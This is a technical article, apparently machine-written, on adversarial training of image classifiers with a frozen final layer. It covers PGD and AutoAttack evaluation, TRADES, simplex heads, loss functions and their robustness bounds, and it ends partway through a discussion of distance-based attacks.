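# Adversarial training with a frozen classification head

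## Adversarial training and the classification head

Adversarial training is a way to make neural-network classifiers resistant to adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, that an attacker has altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the network's answer. Developers continually generate such inputs during training and train the network on them with the correct labels. Normally this training updates every weight in the network. In adversarial training with a frozen classification head, the weights of the last layer, which converts the network's internal description of an image into one score per class, stay fixed, and the earlier layers have to adapt to it.

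The frozen classification head contains only 5,120 of the roughly 11 million weights in ResNet-18, a standard image network, when there are ten classes. But every training gradient reaches the other layers through it, as does every gradient an attacker computes, which raises the question of whether the head should learn from attacks at all.

### Encoder, head and loss

Call everything before the last layer the encoder. It maps an input image $x$ to a list of numbers $z = f(x)$, the feature vector, which has 512 entries in ResNet-18. The last layer is the head. It holds one weight vector $w_k$ for each class $k$, of the same length as $z$, and the score (or logit) of class $k$ is the inner product

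$$s_k = w_k \cdot z .$$

The network predicts the class with the largest logit. Many heads also add a constant to each logit, which we can ignore here. A logit is large when the feature vector is long and points the same way as the class's weight vector, so training pushes the encoder to map pictures of cats to features that point towards the cat weight vector and away from the others. In ordinary training the weight vectors move as well, so the features and weight vectors adjust to each other.

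The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the correct class $y$ receives:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad L = -\log p_y = -s_y + \log \sum_j e^{s_j} .$$

If three classes have logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the loss is 0.41 when the first class is correct. Multiplying all three logits by ten leaves the prediction unchanged, but the probability of the first class rises to 0.99995 and the loss falls almost to zero. This sensitivity to scale has misled many robustness evaluations.

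### The threat model and PGD

A threat model specifies what an attacker knows and how much they may change the input. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, sets out the usual choices. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sets of small colour images in 10 and 100 classes, the main limit is 8/255 in the maximum norm, which lets every colour value of every pixel shift at once by up to 8 levels on a scale of 0 to 255. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the limit is 4/255. A second CIFAR-10 track limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation to 0.5, with colour values rescaled to 0–1. This limit is tighter in practice, since shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of about 1.7.

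The attacker in this setting knows the whole model, including the frozen head's weights, so any protection the head gives cannot depend on keeping those weights secret.

Finding the worst perturbation within the budget exactly is infeasible for networks of any useful size. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeats one small step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

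The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction that raises the loss for each colour value. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every value moves up or down by the same step size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then returns any value that has gone over the budget to the nearest allowed value. For example, if a value started at 100 and the budget is 8 levels, a step from 107 to 109 is cut back to 108. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of this kind, with a step size equal to the full budget.

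### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form. Write $W$ for the head's weight vectors taken together and $\varepsilon$ for the budget. The objective is

$$\min_{f,\,W}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(W f(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

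In the inner maximum, an attacker chooses the permitted perturbation $\delta$ that increases the loss most. In the outer minimum, the trainer adjusts the encoder and head together to reduce the average of this worst-case loss. If that average were close to zero, no permitted perturbation would fool the network on typical inputs.

In each training step, the trainer draws a batch of labelled images, moves each to a random point within its perturbation budget, and runs PGD on it with the network's weights fixed. Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of 2 pixel levels each on CIFAR-10. The network then classifies the perturbed images instead of the originals, and the trainer computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the encoder and head weights and updates both. For the next batch, the trainer runs a new attack on the updated network. With a frozen head, the trainer updates only the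 encoder, but the attack's gradient still passes through the head to reach the input.

Training on the perturbed images may not lower the worst-case loss, since each update also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, guarantees that it does for smooth functions and exact maxima. Neural networks satisfy neither condition, but Mądry and colleagues found experimentally that the adversarial loss fell consistently during training. Their wide CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% accuracy on unaltered images after adversarial training, compared with 95.2% after normal training. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the adversarially trained network reached 45.8%.

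*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a large comparison of ways to adapt pretrained networks, estimates that adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes roughly ten times as much computation as normal training. Replacing PGD with a single-step attack reduces the computation but can cause catastrophic overfitting, which Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) describe in *SORA*. Within a few passes through the data, accuracy against PGD drops to nearly zero while accuracy against the single-step attack climbs, sometimes above accuracy on unaltered images. This happens because the network has learned to handle little beyond the particular perturbations it trained on.

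### TRADES

The min-max objective has no setting for how much ordinary accuracy one is willing to give up. TRADES, the most widely used alternative, adds one. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from the observation that a classifier can fail under attack in two ways. Either it already gets the unaltered image wrong, or it gets it right but the image lies so close to a decision boundary that a permitted perturbation carries it across. The TRADES loss has one term for each:

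$$L\big(W f(x),\, y\big) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big).$$

Here $p(x)$ is the vector of class probabilities for $x$, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term penalizes errors on the clean image. The second penalizes differences between the outputs for the clean and perturbed images, without using the label. The attack therefore looks for the perturbation that changes the output most. It has to start from a small random perturbation, because at the clean image the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero.

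The weight $\beta$ ($1/\lambda$ in the original notation) controls the balance between the two terms. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues measured 91.31% clean accuracy and 26.53% accuracy under 20-step PGD at a weight of 0.1. At a weight of 1 the figures were 87.01% and 44.68%, and at 5 they were 81.72% and 50.64%. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 therefore gains about 18 points of robust accuracy and loses about 4 points of clean accuracy, while raising it from 1 to 5 gains about 6 and loses about 5. To show an improvement over adversarial training, a new method has to beat this whole curve, since changing $\beta$ is enough to move along it.

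### Why PGD stopped being the yardstick

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under every perturbation in the budget. Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly at realistic scale, so researchers estimate an upper bound by running an attack and counting the images the model still classifies correctly. A weak attack makes this bound loose and can make a defence look stronger than it is.

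Sometimes the model itself makes the attack bad. The name for this is gradient masking: harmful perturbations exist, but the gradients don't lead to them. Cross-entropy makes it easy to produce by accident. Its gradient with respect to the input is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x s_y + \sum_{k \ne y} p_k \nabla_x s_k ,$$

and when the model gives the correct class a probability of almost exactly 1, every coefficient in this expression goes to zero. As the three-class example showed, large logits are enough to bring that about. The computer then rounds the gradient to zero and PGD stands still.

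*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports a case of this. A published CIFAR-10 model had a clean accuracy of 81.30%, and a refined PGD attack on the cross-entropy loss reduced it only to 79.67%. Nearly all the model's gradient entries were zero. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes no prediction, made ordinary PGD far more effective. The paper's full set of attacks reduced the model's accuracy to 40.22%.

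That set is AutoAttack. Its first two members are versions of PGD that choose their own step size, halving it when progress stalls and restarting from the best point so far. One of them uses cross-entropy. The other uses a loss built on a ratio of logit differences,

$$-\frac{s_y - \max_{k \ne y} s_k}{s_{(1)} - s_{(3)}},$$

where $s_{(1)}$ and $s_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all logits by ten leaves this ratio alone. (AutoAttack runs a variant aimed at specific wrong classes.) The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients at all. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it.

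Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. They found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but one case, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in 8. The drop was comparatively small for plain adversarial training, with the model of Mądry and colleagues falling from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. Some frozen-head models also show large gaps between PGD and AutoAttack, particularly those trained only on clean images.

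The choice of attack can change how methods rank as well as lower their measured robustness. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several standard losses. Under ten-step PGD, MART, a variant that gives misclassified images extra weight, reached 53.61% accuracy, against 51.81% for ordinary adversarial training. Under AutoAttack the two nearly tied, with MART at 46.70% and ordinary adversarial training at 46.74%, and MART's clean accuracy was 5 points lower (77.93% against 82.92%). TRADES reached 79.67% clean accuracy and 47.62% under AutoAttack. These results are sensible reference points for a frozen-head method on a network of this size.

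AutoAttack is still the standard tool of the RobustBench leaderboard (*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, 2026), but it too gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues exclude models that randomise their output or have zero gradients by design, because no standard attack handles those reliably, and they invite attacks tailored to individual defences. The literature review in *Auto-ART* (2026) cites evidence that even TRADES, a familiar method, shows gradient masking under certain combinations of batch size, learning rate and $\beta$.

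### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

Papers on robust training tend to compare robust models with each other and leave out what a normally trained network would have scored. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) adds that comparison. It takes the clean accuracy of each of 186 RobustBench models and subtracts that of several normally trained references, including the best model on public leaderboards and a model of the same architecture. Only 90 of the 186 models have an exact architecture match, and the last column below uses those 90. Gaps are means, in percentage points.

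| Dataset and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean AutoAttack accuracy | Gap to best normal model | Gap to same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, maximum norm 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −12.01 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean norm 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −7.71 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, maximum norm 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −29.47 | −13.96 |
| ImageNet, maximum norm 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −17.88 | −8.52 |

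The last column is the relevant one for frozen heads. Freezing a layer doesn't give a ResNet a better architecture, so it could plausibly recover at most the part of the gap that robust training itself causes. That part is about 8 points on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget and perhaps 14 on CIFAR-100, where only ten models have an exact match.

Those figures are rough. Bunzel took the normal accuracies from published papers and code repositories, which used different training recipes, without retraining any models. About a quarter of the robust models on the main CIFAR-10 track also used extra training data, which raises clean accuracy, so the figures understate the accuracy lost to adversarial training. The strongest models do better than the average. The most robust CIFAR-10 entry has 93.6% clean accuracy, 5.9 points below the best normal model, and 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. The newest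 entries date from 2024.

### Three kinds of frozen head

A frozen head, in the strict sense, receives no updates during adversarial training. Its weights are usually either computed from a formula before training starts (a preset head) or taken from an already trained model (an inherited head). For ten classes, a preset head can consist of ten weight vectors of equal length with the largest possible equal angles between them. An inherited head can come from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Its text encoder turns a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" into a vector that can serve as the weight vector for dogs.

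A partly frozen head learns only from clean images. In the method Adv-DPNP, clean images update the head, which is then frozen while perturbed versions of those images train the encoder.

Freezing the head is easy to confuse with linear probing, which freezes the encoder and trains the head. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* included linear probing as a low-compute way to adapt a pretrained network and found that it did much worse than training every layer. A linear probe can only redraw decision boundaries over the features the encoder already produces. It cannot prevent a small perturbation from greatly changing those features, whereas a frozen-head method trains the layers that could.

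## What freezing the head changes in the training objective

Freezing the head removes one variable from the minimisation and leaves the rest of the min-max problem alone. If $W_0$ holds the fixed weight vectors, the trainer solves

$$\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(W_0 f(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

The attacker's problem keeps its form, with $W_0$ in place of $W$, but the head's own update disappears. In ordinary adversarial training with cross-entropy, a perturbed image with feature vector $z'$ contributes the gradient

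$$\nabla_{w_k} L = \big(p_k - [k=y]\big)\, z'$$

to the weight vector of class $k$, where $[k=y]$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Each step adds some of the perturbed feature vector to the correct class's weights and subtracts some from every other class's, so the decision boundaries shift with the current attack. With a frozen head the boundaries stay put in feature space.

Write $R(f,W)$ for the average worst-case loss. Every encoder that the trainer could pair with $W_0$ is also available in the joint problem, by setting $W$ to $W_0$, and so

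$$\min_{f} R(f, W_0) \;\ge\; \min_{f,\,W} R(f, W).$$

Freezing the head cannot lower the best attainable training loss. If a frozen-head network does better on test images, it must be because training gets closer to its optimum, the solution generalises better, or the trainer has switched to a loss that only works with a fixed head.

### When the two optima are equal

Suppose joint training has found an encoder $f^*$ and a head $W^*$. A frozen-head network can match them if some encoder $g$ produces the same scores through $W_0$. When the $K$ weight vectors in $W_0$ are linearly independent, which requires at least $K$ feature dimensions, there is an explicit one:

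$$g(x) = W_0^{\top}\big(W_0 W_0^{\top}\big)^{-1} W^* f^*(x).$$

Multiplying by $W_0$ gives back $W^* f^*(x)$. The two networks produce the same scores on every input, including perturbed ones, so the attacker faces the same problem in both and the losses are identical.

Cross-entropy requires slightly less than linear independence of the head's class weight vectors. Adding the same number to all scores leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the head only has to produce the right scores up to a common shift. A head of rank $K-1$ is enough if the one direction it cannot produce is that shift.

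Theoretical work on the last layer usually assumes that the encoder can output any feature vector for any training image. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021) justify this strong assumption in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* on the grounds that modern networks have enough weights to memorise their training data. They tested this by giving CIFAR-10 images random labels. Wide enough networks still fitted every label, and their features fell into the same regular arrangement as with the true labels.

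Robust training asks for more, because the encoder has to behave well on the whole neighbourhood of each image and not just at one point. But the construction of $g$ also needs less than the assumption provides. It only requires that the encoder can apply one more linear map to its output. An encoder that ends in an unrestricted linear layer can absorb the map into that layer, however small the network is. (This argument is plain linear algebra, not a theorem from the literature.)

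Networks that reach equal minima of the training objective can still differ. Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with three different optimisers, and all three networks reached the same feature geometry on the training set but had notably different test accuracy.

### The simplex head

Most preset heads aim at the arrangement mentioned earlier, with equal lengths and the largest possible equal angles, which is called a simplex head. Write $c$ for the common length of its $K$ weight vectors. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning*, give the standard formula. With the weight vectors as columns and the length restored, it reads

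$$W_0^{\top} = c\,\sqrt{\tfrac{K}{K-1}}\;U\Big(I - \tfrac{1}{K}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}\Big), \qquad \frac{w_i \cdot w_j}{c^2} = -\frac{1}{K-1} \quad (i \ne j),$$

where $U$ has $K$ orthonormal columns and sets the orientation of the arrangement in feature space.

The largest cosine between pairs of weight vectors cannot be less than $-1/(K-1)$, because the squared length of the sum of all the vectors cannot be negative. That squared length is $Kc^2$ plus the $K(K-1)$ inner products between different vectors, so the average cosine is at least $-1/(K-1)$, and the largest is at least the average. Three vectors reach the limit when they point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, 120 degrees apart, and four when they point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron. The angle is about 96.4 degrees for ten classes and about 90.6 for a hundred, so with many classes the vectors of a simplex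 head are nearly orthogonal, as Zhu and colleagues point out. A simplex head needs at least $K-1$ feature dimensions.

At the limit, the weight vectors sum to zero, so the scores of any input also sum to zero. The head has rank $K-1$, and the only direction missing from its output is a shift of every score by the same amount, which does not change the softmax output. With cross-entropy and a flexible enough encoder, freezing a simplex head does not raise the lowest attainable loss.

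The orientation of the simplex is arbitrary in theory but can affect training speed. *Guiding Neural Collapse* (2024) computes the simplex nearest to the network's current features at each iteration and uses that as the head. The paper reports faster convergence and less variation between random starts.

### Non-negative and normalised features

The encoder in a standard ResNet ends in a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, followed by averaging, so every entry of the feature vector is zero or positive. *Improve Adversarial Robustness via Weight Penalization on Classification Layer* (Xu, Li and Yang, 2020) shows how this can make a preset head fail, using an example with three classes and two feature dimensions. If the weight vectors form a preset triangle, both entries of the third class's vector can be negative, so its score is never positive. The three scores sum to zero, so another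 class always scores at least as high, and the network gets every image of the third class wrong.

The same thing can happen in 512 dimensions. *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks* (Pang, Du and Zhu, 2018) builds a simplex head one coordinate at a time, which gives the last class a vector with no positive entries. Features that have passed through a ReLU can't reach that class because they are never negative.

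A different orientation avoids the problem for cross-entropy. In their experiments with frozen heads, Zhu and colleagues took $U$ to be the first $K$ columns of the identity matrix. Each class then has a positive weight on its own coordinate and small negative weights on the other classes' coordinates. Non-negative features can produce any set of scores through this head, up to a constant added to every score, so the two optima remain equal.

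A loss that pulls features all the way to the weight vector is harder to satisfy, because the closest non-negative features can get to $w_y$ is $w_y$ with its negative entries set to zero. With ten classes and weight vectors of length 10, the remaining squared distance is 10 for every class in the orientation of Zhu and colleagues, around 50 after a random rotation, and the full 100 for the last class in the recursive recipe.

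One remedy, used by Xu and colleagues, is to replace the final ReLU with tanh, whose outputs can be positive or negative. Another is to subtract the average feature vector before the head. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) shows that ReLU networks can end up with orthogonal class means rather than a simplex, and that subtracting the overall mean turns any such arrangement into a simplex. Adding a trainable constant to each score has the same effect as this subtraction.

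The second failure concerns networks that rescale every feature vector to length 1 and multiply the scores by a fixed scale $\gamma$. The map in $g$ changes lengths, so it is no longer available. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Classification and Feature Learning by Analyzing Their Loss Functions*, prove that with features and weights of length 1 and equally many images per class, the average cross-entropy satisfies

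$$L \;\ge\; \log\Big(1 + (K-1)\,e^{-\gamma K/(K-1)}\Big).$$

The clean loss reaches its lower bound only if the weight vectors form a simplex and every feature vector equals the weight vector of its class. The worst-case loss is never below the clean loss, so the same bound applies to adversarial training. A frozen head can reach this bound only if its weight vectors form a simplex.

The shortfall depends on the angles. If every pair of weight vectors has cosine $\rho$, a short calculation with Jensen's inequality gives the lowest loss that a frozen head allows:

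$$\log\Big(1 + (K-1)\,e^{-\gamma\sqrt{(1-\rho)K/(K-1)}}\Big).$$

With ten classes and $\gamma = 8$, a scale that Li and colleagues use, the floor is 0.0012 for a simplex and 0.0020 for orthogonal vectors, a difference that hardly matters in practice. For vectors with a pairwise cosine of 0.8, it is 0.19. Normalisation is therefore a minor concern for orthogonal preset heads but a real one for an inherited head with similar class vectors, unless the scale is large.

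### Fixed heads in ordinary training

Fixed heads had a record in ordinary training before anyone combined them with adversarial training. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2018), in *Fix Your Classifier*, wanted to save memory and computation. They replaced the learned head with random orthogonal vectors of length 1, rescaled the features to length 1 as well, and left only a single scale factor and one constant per class to train. Accuracy on validation images barely moved:

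| Network | Dataset | Learned head | Fixed head | Head's share of all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | CIFAR-10 | 93.03% | 93.14% | 0.07% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | 77.73% | 77.67% | 4.2% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 75.3% | 75.3% | 8.0% |
| DenseNet-169 | ImageNet | 76.2% | 76% | 11.8% |
| ShuffleNet | ImageNet | 65.9% | 65.4% | 52.6% |

On CIFAR-10, validation accuracy was the same with the fixed head, but training error was considerably higher. The inequality between the two optima predicts the direction of this difference. Hoffer and colleagues suspect that training error rose because the network can no longer fit a difficult training image by lengthening its feature vector. If so, the gap is due to normalisation rather than freezing, but the experiment changed both at once.

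The theory gives no guarantee when there are more classes than feature dimensions, because the head's weights then limit which combinations of scores are possible, and training can't change those limits if the head is frozen. Hoffer and colleagues also tested this case, using 512 and 256 features for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and still matched the learned head's accuracy.

Hoffer and colleagues' method did worse on language modelling, where the classes are about 33,000 words. Random orthogonal vectors gave poor results. Fixed vectors from word2vec, which places related words near each other, did much better, but their perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was still 81.2, against 74.1 for the learned version. They suggest that orthogonal heads struggle when classes are strongly related. An inherited head might do better in that case, because its vectors already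 encode which classes resemble each other.

Later work replaced orthogonal vectors with maximally separated ones. *Regular Polytope Networks* (2021) found that features gathered more closely around these fixed weights as training went on. Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. In each case, a frozen simplex head matched the learned head's test accuracy. All of these results concern clean images, so they show that freezing the head need not lower clean accuracy but provide no evidence about robustness.

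### Three losses on a frozen head

Freezing the head widens the choice of loss. The main candidates affect the feature vector differently, as their gradients with respect to $z$ show.

For cross-entropy the gradient is

$$\nabla_z L_{\mathrm{CE}} = -(1-p_y)\,w_y + \sum_{k\ne y} p_k w_k = \sum_k p_k w_k - w_y .$$

Yang and colleagues call the two parts of the first expression "pull" and "push". A gradient step moves the feature towards the correct class's weight vector and away from every other class's vector, in proportion to the probability that class receives.

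The second loss is half the squared distance between the feature vector and a fixed class centre, which in a preset head is the class's weight vector:

$$L_{\mathrm{dist}} = \tfrac12\|z-w_y\|^2, \qquad \nabla_z L_{\mathrm{dist}} = z - w_y .$$

Expanding the square shows how it relates to cross-entropy:

$$\begin{aligned}
L_{\mathrm{dist}} &= -\,w_y\cdot z + \tfrac12\|z\|^2 + \tfrac12 c^2,\\
L_{\mathrm{CE}} &= -\,w_y\cdot z + \log\sum_k e^{w_k\cdot z}.
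\end{aligned}$$

Cross-entropy and squared distance reward a high score for the correct class in the same way. To limit how the encoder can raise that score, cross-entropy adds a term that grows with the other classes' scores, whereas squared distance penalises the length of the feature vector. Squared distance doesn't involve the other classes, so the separation between classes comes entirely from where the designer put the centres.

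The squared distance only makes sense with a frozen head, because if the centres could learn, the encoder and head could both shrink to zero and reach a loss of zero with a useless classifier. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) note in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* that the center loss, an earlier method with moving centres, has this flaw and has to be combined with cross-entropy. With the squared distance alone, training the head jointly with the encoder lowers the minimum loss but gives a worse classifier than freezing the head.

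Both gradients point from a current position to $w_y$. For the squared distance, that position is the feature itself, and for cross-entropy it is the probability-weighted average of the weight vectors. In a simplex head with ten classes and weight vectors of length 10, a feature halfway between the correct weight vector and a rival's gives each of the two classes a probability of one half. The gradients then coincide, with a length of about 7.5. If the feature moves to 60% of the correct vector plus 40% of the rival's, the score difference is already 22 and the rival's probability is about $2\times10^{-10}$. The cross-entropy gradient is then nearly zero, while the gradient of the squared distance still has a length of 6.

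Training with the squared distance therefore continues to tighten the features long after cross-entropy has stopped. Pang, Xu and colleagues favor the squared distance for this reason, arguing that softmax spreads features too thinly for robust learning. A network trained with the squared distance is also prone to gradient masking when PGD uses cross-entropy as its loss.

Putting distances inside a softmax does not bring the length penalty back. Pang, Xu and colleagues show that if the centres have equal length, then

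$$\frac{e^{-\|z-w_y\|^2/2}}{\sum_k e^{-\|z-w_k\|^2/2}} = \frac{e^{w_y\cdot z}}{\sum_k e^{w_k\cdot z}},$$

because the factor containing $\|z\|^2$ cancels. A softmax over distances to fixed centres is ordinary cross-entropy on a frozen head under another name.

The network can still estimate class probabilities when the loss drops the rival classes. *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers* (2021) also trains by regression onto the corners of a simplex. For an image that could belong to several classes, the expected squared distance is lowest at the average of the class centres, weighted by the true class probabilities $P_k$. With a simplex head, the score of class $k$ at that point is $c^2(KP_k-1)/(K-1)$, so the most probable class still scores highest. However, probabilities calculated from the scores can fall outside the range 0 to 1. With ten classes,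 a feature at twice its class centre would give a probability of 1.9.

Yang and colleagues' dot-regression loss penalises only the gap between the correct class's score and its largest possible value, with features of bounded length. Its gradient therefore only pulls a feature toward the correct class's centre. They argue that also pushing the feature away from other centres, as cross-entropy does, can deflect it if it starts near the wrong one. On ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet with very uneven class sizes, a frozen simplex head with this loss reached 41.8% accuracy after 90 passes through the data, compared with 34.6% for a learned head with cross-entropy. After 180 passes the figures were 44.7% and 44.3%, so the benefit was mostly faster training.

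The third loss compares the perturbed image's features $z'=f(x+\delta)$ with those of the clean image:

$$L_{\mathrm{match}} = \tfrac12\|z'-z\|^2, \qquad \nabla_{z'} L_{\mathrm{match}} = z'-z .$$

A loss that matches the perturbed features $z'$ to the clean features $z$ uses neither the label nor the head. An encoder that outputs the same vector for every image would minimise this loss, so it needs either a classification loss beside it or a fixed target, such as the clean features of a frozen copy of the original encoder. Feature matching protects any head, because the score of class $k$ can change by at most $\|w_k\|\,\|z'-z\|$. FARE and LORE, two methods for CLIP encoders, use losses of this kind. TRADES instead matches the probabilities after the softmax. The gradient of its second term with respect to $z'$ is $\sum_k (p'_k-p_k)\,w_k$, where $p'_k$ is the probability for the perturbed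 image, so the term does not penalise feature changes that leave the head's output unchanged.

| Loss | Gradient at the perturbed feature $z'$ | Uses the label | Uses rival classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | $\sum_k p'_k w_k - w_y$ | yes | yes |
| Squared distance to centre | $z'-w_y$ | yes | no |
| Feature matching | $z'-z$ | no | no |
| TRADES, second term | $\sum_k (p'_k-p_k)\,w_k$ | no | yes |

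### From distance to robust error

The squared distance from a feature to its own class centre does not depend on the other centres, but a small enough value still guarantees a correct prediction. Let $h$ be half the smallest distance between two centres, and suppose the feature is closer than $h$ to its own centre. Every other centre is at least $2h$ from the correct one, so by the triangle inequality it is more than $h$ from the feature, which makes the correct centre the nearest. If all weight vectors have length $c$, then $\|z-w_k\|^2 = \|z\|^2 - 2\,w_k\cdot z + c^2$, so the class with the nearest centre also has the highest score. *An Orthogonal Classifier for Improving the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (Xu, Li and Yang, 2021) uses this equivalence.

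For centres of length $c$ the squared half-distance is

$$h^2 = \frac{K c^2}{2(K-1)} \;\text{ (simplex)}, \qquad h^2 = \frac{c^2}{2} \;\text{ (orthogonal)}.$$

Pang, Du and Zhu prove that only the simplex arrangement reaches the maximum value. They use the half-distance as an approximate measure of robustness, assuming that features follow a standard normal distribution around their centres. However, this distance is between feature vectors, while an attacker's budget limits the change in pixels. How far a permitted change in pixels can move the features depends on the encoder.

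Training on worst-case distances deals with that directly. The following bound is a short calculation of its own and does not come from the papers cited. For each training image let

$$D(x,y) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|f(x+\delta)-w_y\|^2 .$$

If $D$ is below $h^2$, no permitted perturbation changes the prediction. A robust error is therefore possible only on images where $D$ is at least $h^2$. Markov's inequality says that a non-negative quantity with mean $m$ can reach a value $a$ in at most a fraction $m/a$ of cases, which gives

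$$\text{robust training error} \;\le\; \Pr\big(D \ge h^2\big) \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[D]}{h^2}.$$

With ten classes and centres of length 10, $h^2$ is 55.6 for a simplex head and 50 for an orthogonal one. If the mean worst-case squared distance is 20, the robust error on the training set is at most 36% with the simplex head and 40% with the orthogonal head. The orthogonal bound is $K/(K-1)$ times the simplex bound, so with a hundred classes the simplex bound is only 1% lower.

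These upper bounds can be far above the actual robust error. If every image had a worst-case squared distance of exactly 20, the robust error would be zero with either head. The bound also requires the true maximum over perturbations. PGD gives only a lower estimate of $D$, so an average measured with PGD does not by itself guarantee a bound on the robust error. A bound that holds for training images may also not hold for test images.

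Cross-entropy also gives a guarantee of this form, whether the head is learned or frozen. A misclassified input gives its correct class a probability of at most one half, so its cross-entropy is at least $\log 2$, about 0.69. If the mean worst-case cross-entropy is 0.25, the robust error is therefore at most 0.25/0.69, or about 36%. The half-distance bound justifies using squared distance in place of cross-entropy, but it doesn't show that squared distance is better.

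The triangle inequality also connects the distance loss with feature matching. In the simplex example, if the clean feature lies 3 units from its centre, a perturbation has to move it at least 4.45 units to change the prediction. *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) derives a condition for robustness in a similar way. It assumes features and weights of length 1 and a limit on how fast the encoder's output can change with its input, then combines that limit with the angles of an approximate simplex.

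All these arguments rely on the head to keep the class centres apart and on the encoder to bring each image's features close to its class centre. The encoder fell short in an experiment in *Learning Towards the Largest Margins* (2022). On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, individual images had smaller margins with fixed, widely separated class vectors than with learned ones, and the fixed vectors hardly improved accuracy.

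### Attacks that maximise distance

The squared distance has a weakness as the attacker's objective. A simplex head for ten classes spans only 9 of ResNet-18's 512 feature dimensions. Split the displacement $z'-w_y$ into a part $u$ inside that span and a part $v$ perpendicular to every weight vector. Then

$$\|z'-w_y\|^2 = \|u\|^2 + \|v\|^2, \qquad W_0 z' = W_0(w_y + u).$$

The loss weights both parts equally, but $v$ has no effect on any score. An attack that maximises the distance can therefore use its whole budget to change $v$ without changing the prediction.

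Suppose an image's feature sits at its centre in the example with length 10, where the correct class scores 100 and the others −11.1. Three displacements show the problem:

| Perturbed feature | Squared distance from centre | Correct score | Highest rival score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway to a rival centre | 55.6 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| 8 units perpendicular to all weights | 64 | 100 | −11.1 |
| Twice the original length | 100 | 200 | −22.2 |

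Of the three, only the first brings the image to the point of misclassification, and it has the smallest distance. The last makes the classifier more certain of the right answer, yet a distance-maximising attack would select it if the encoder allowed all three. This analysis, like the bound, is calculated directly from the loss. How often real encoders allow such harmless changes has to be measured.

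Removing zeros from the head does not solve the problem. Xu, Li and Yang criticise preset heads in which many feature coordinates have zero weight for every class, and propose a head with no zero entries. With $d$ features and $K$ classes, such a head still has at least $d-K$ directions perpendicular to every class's weight vector, though they are now spread across all coordinates.

In training, the harmless displacements are partly useful because pulling them back keeps the features compact, but they replace perturbations that could have changed the prediction. In evaluation, they can make a model look more robust than it is. Pang, Xu and colleagues recommend attacking a distance-trained network through its own distance loss, and use a network with two-dimensional features to illustrate the advantage over a cross-entropy attack. The illustration cannot reveal this weakness because ten centres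 in a plane leave no perpendicular directions for harmless displacements.

Subtracting the distance to a rival centre repairs the attack:

$$\|z'-w_y\|^2 - \|z'-w_j\|^2 = 2\,(w_j - w_y)\cdot z' .$$

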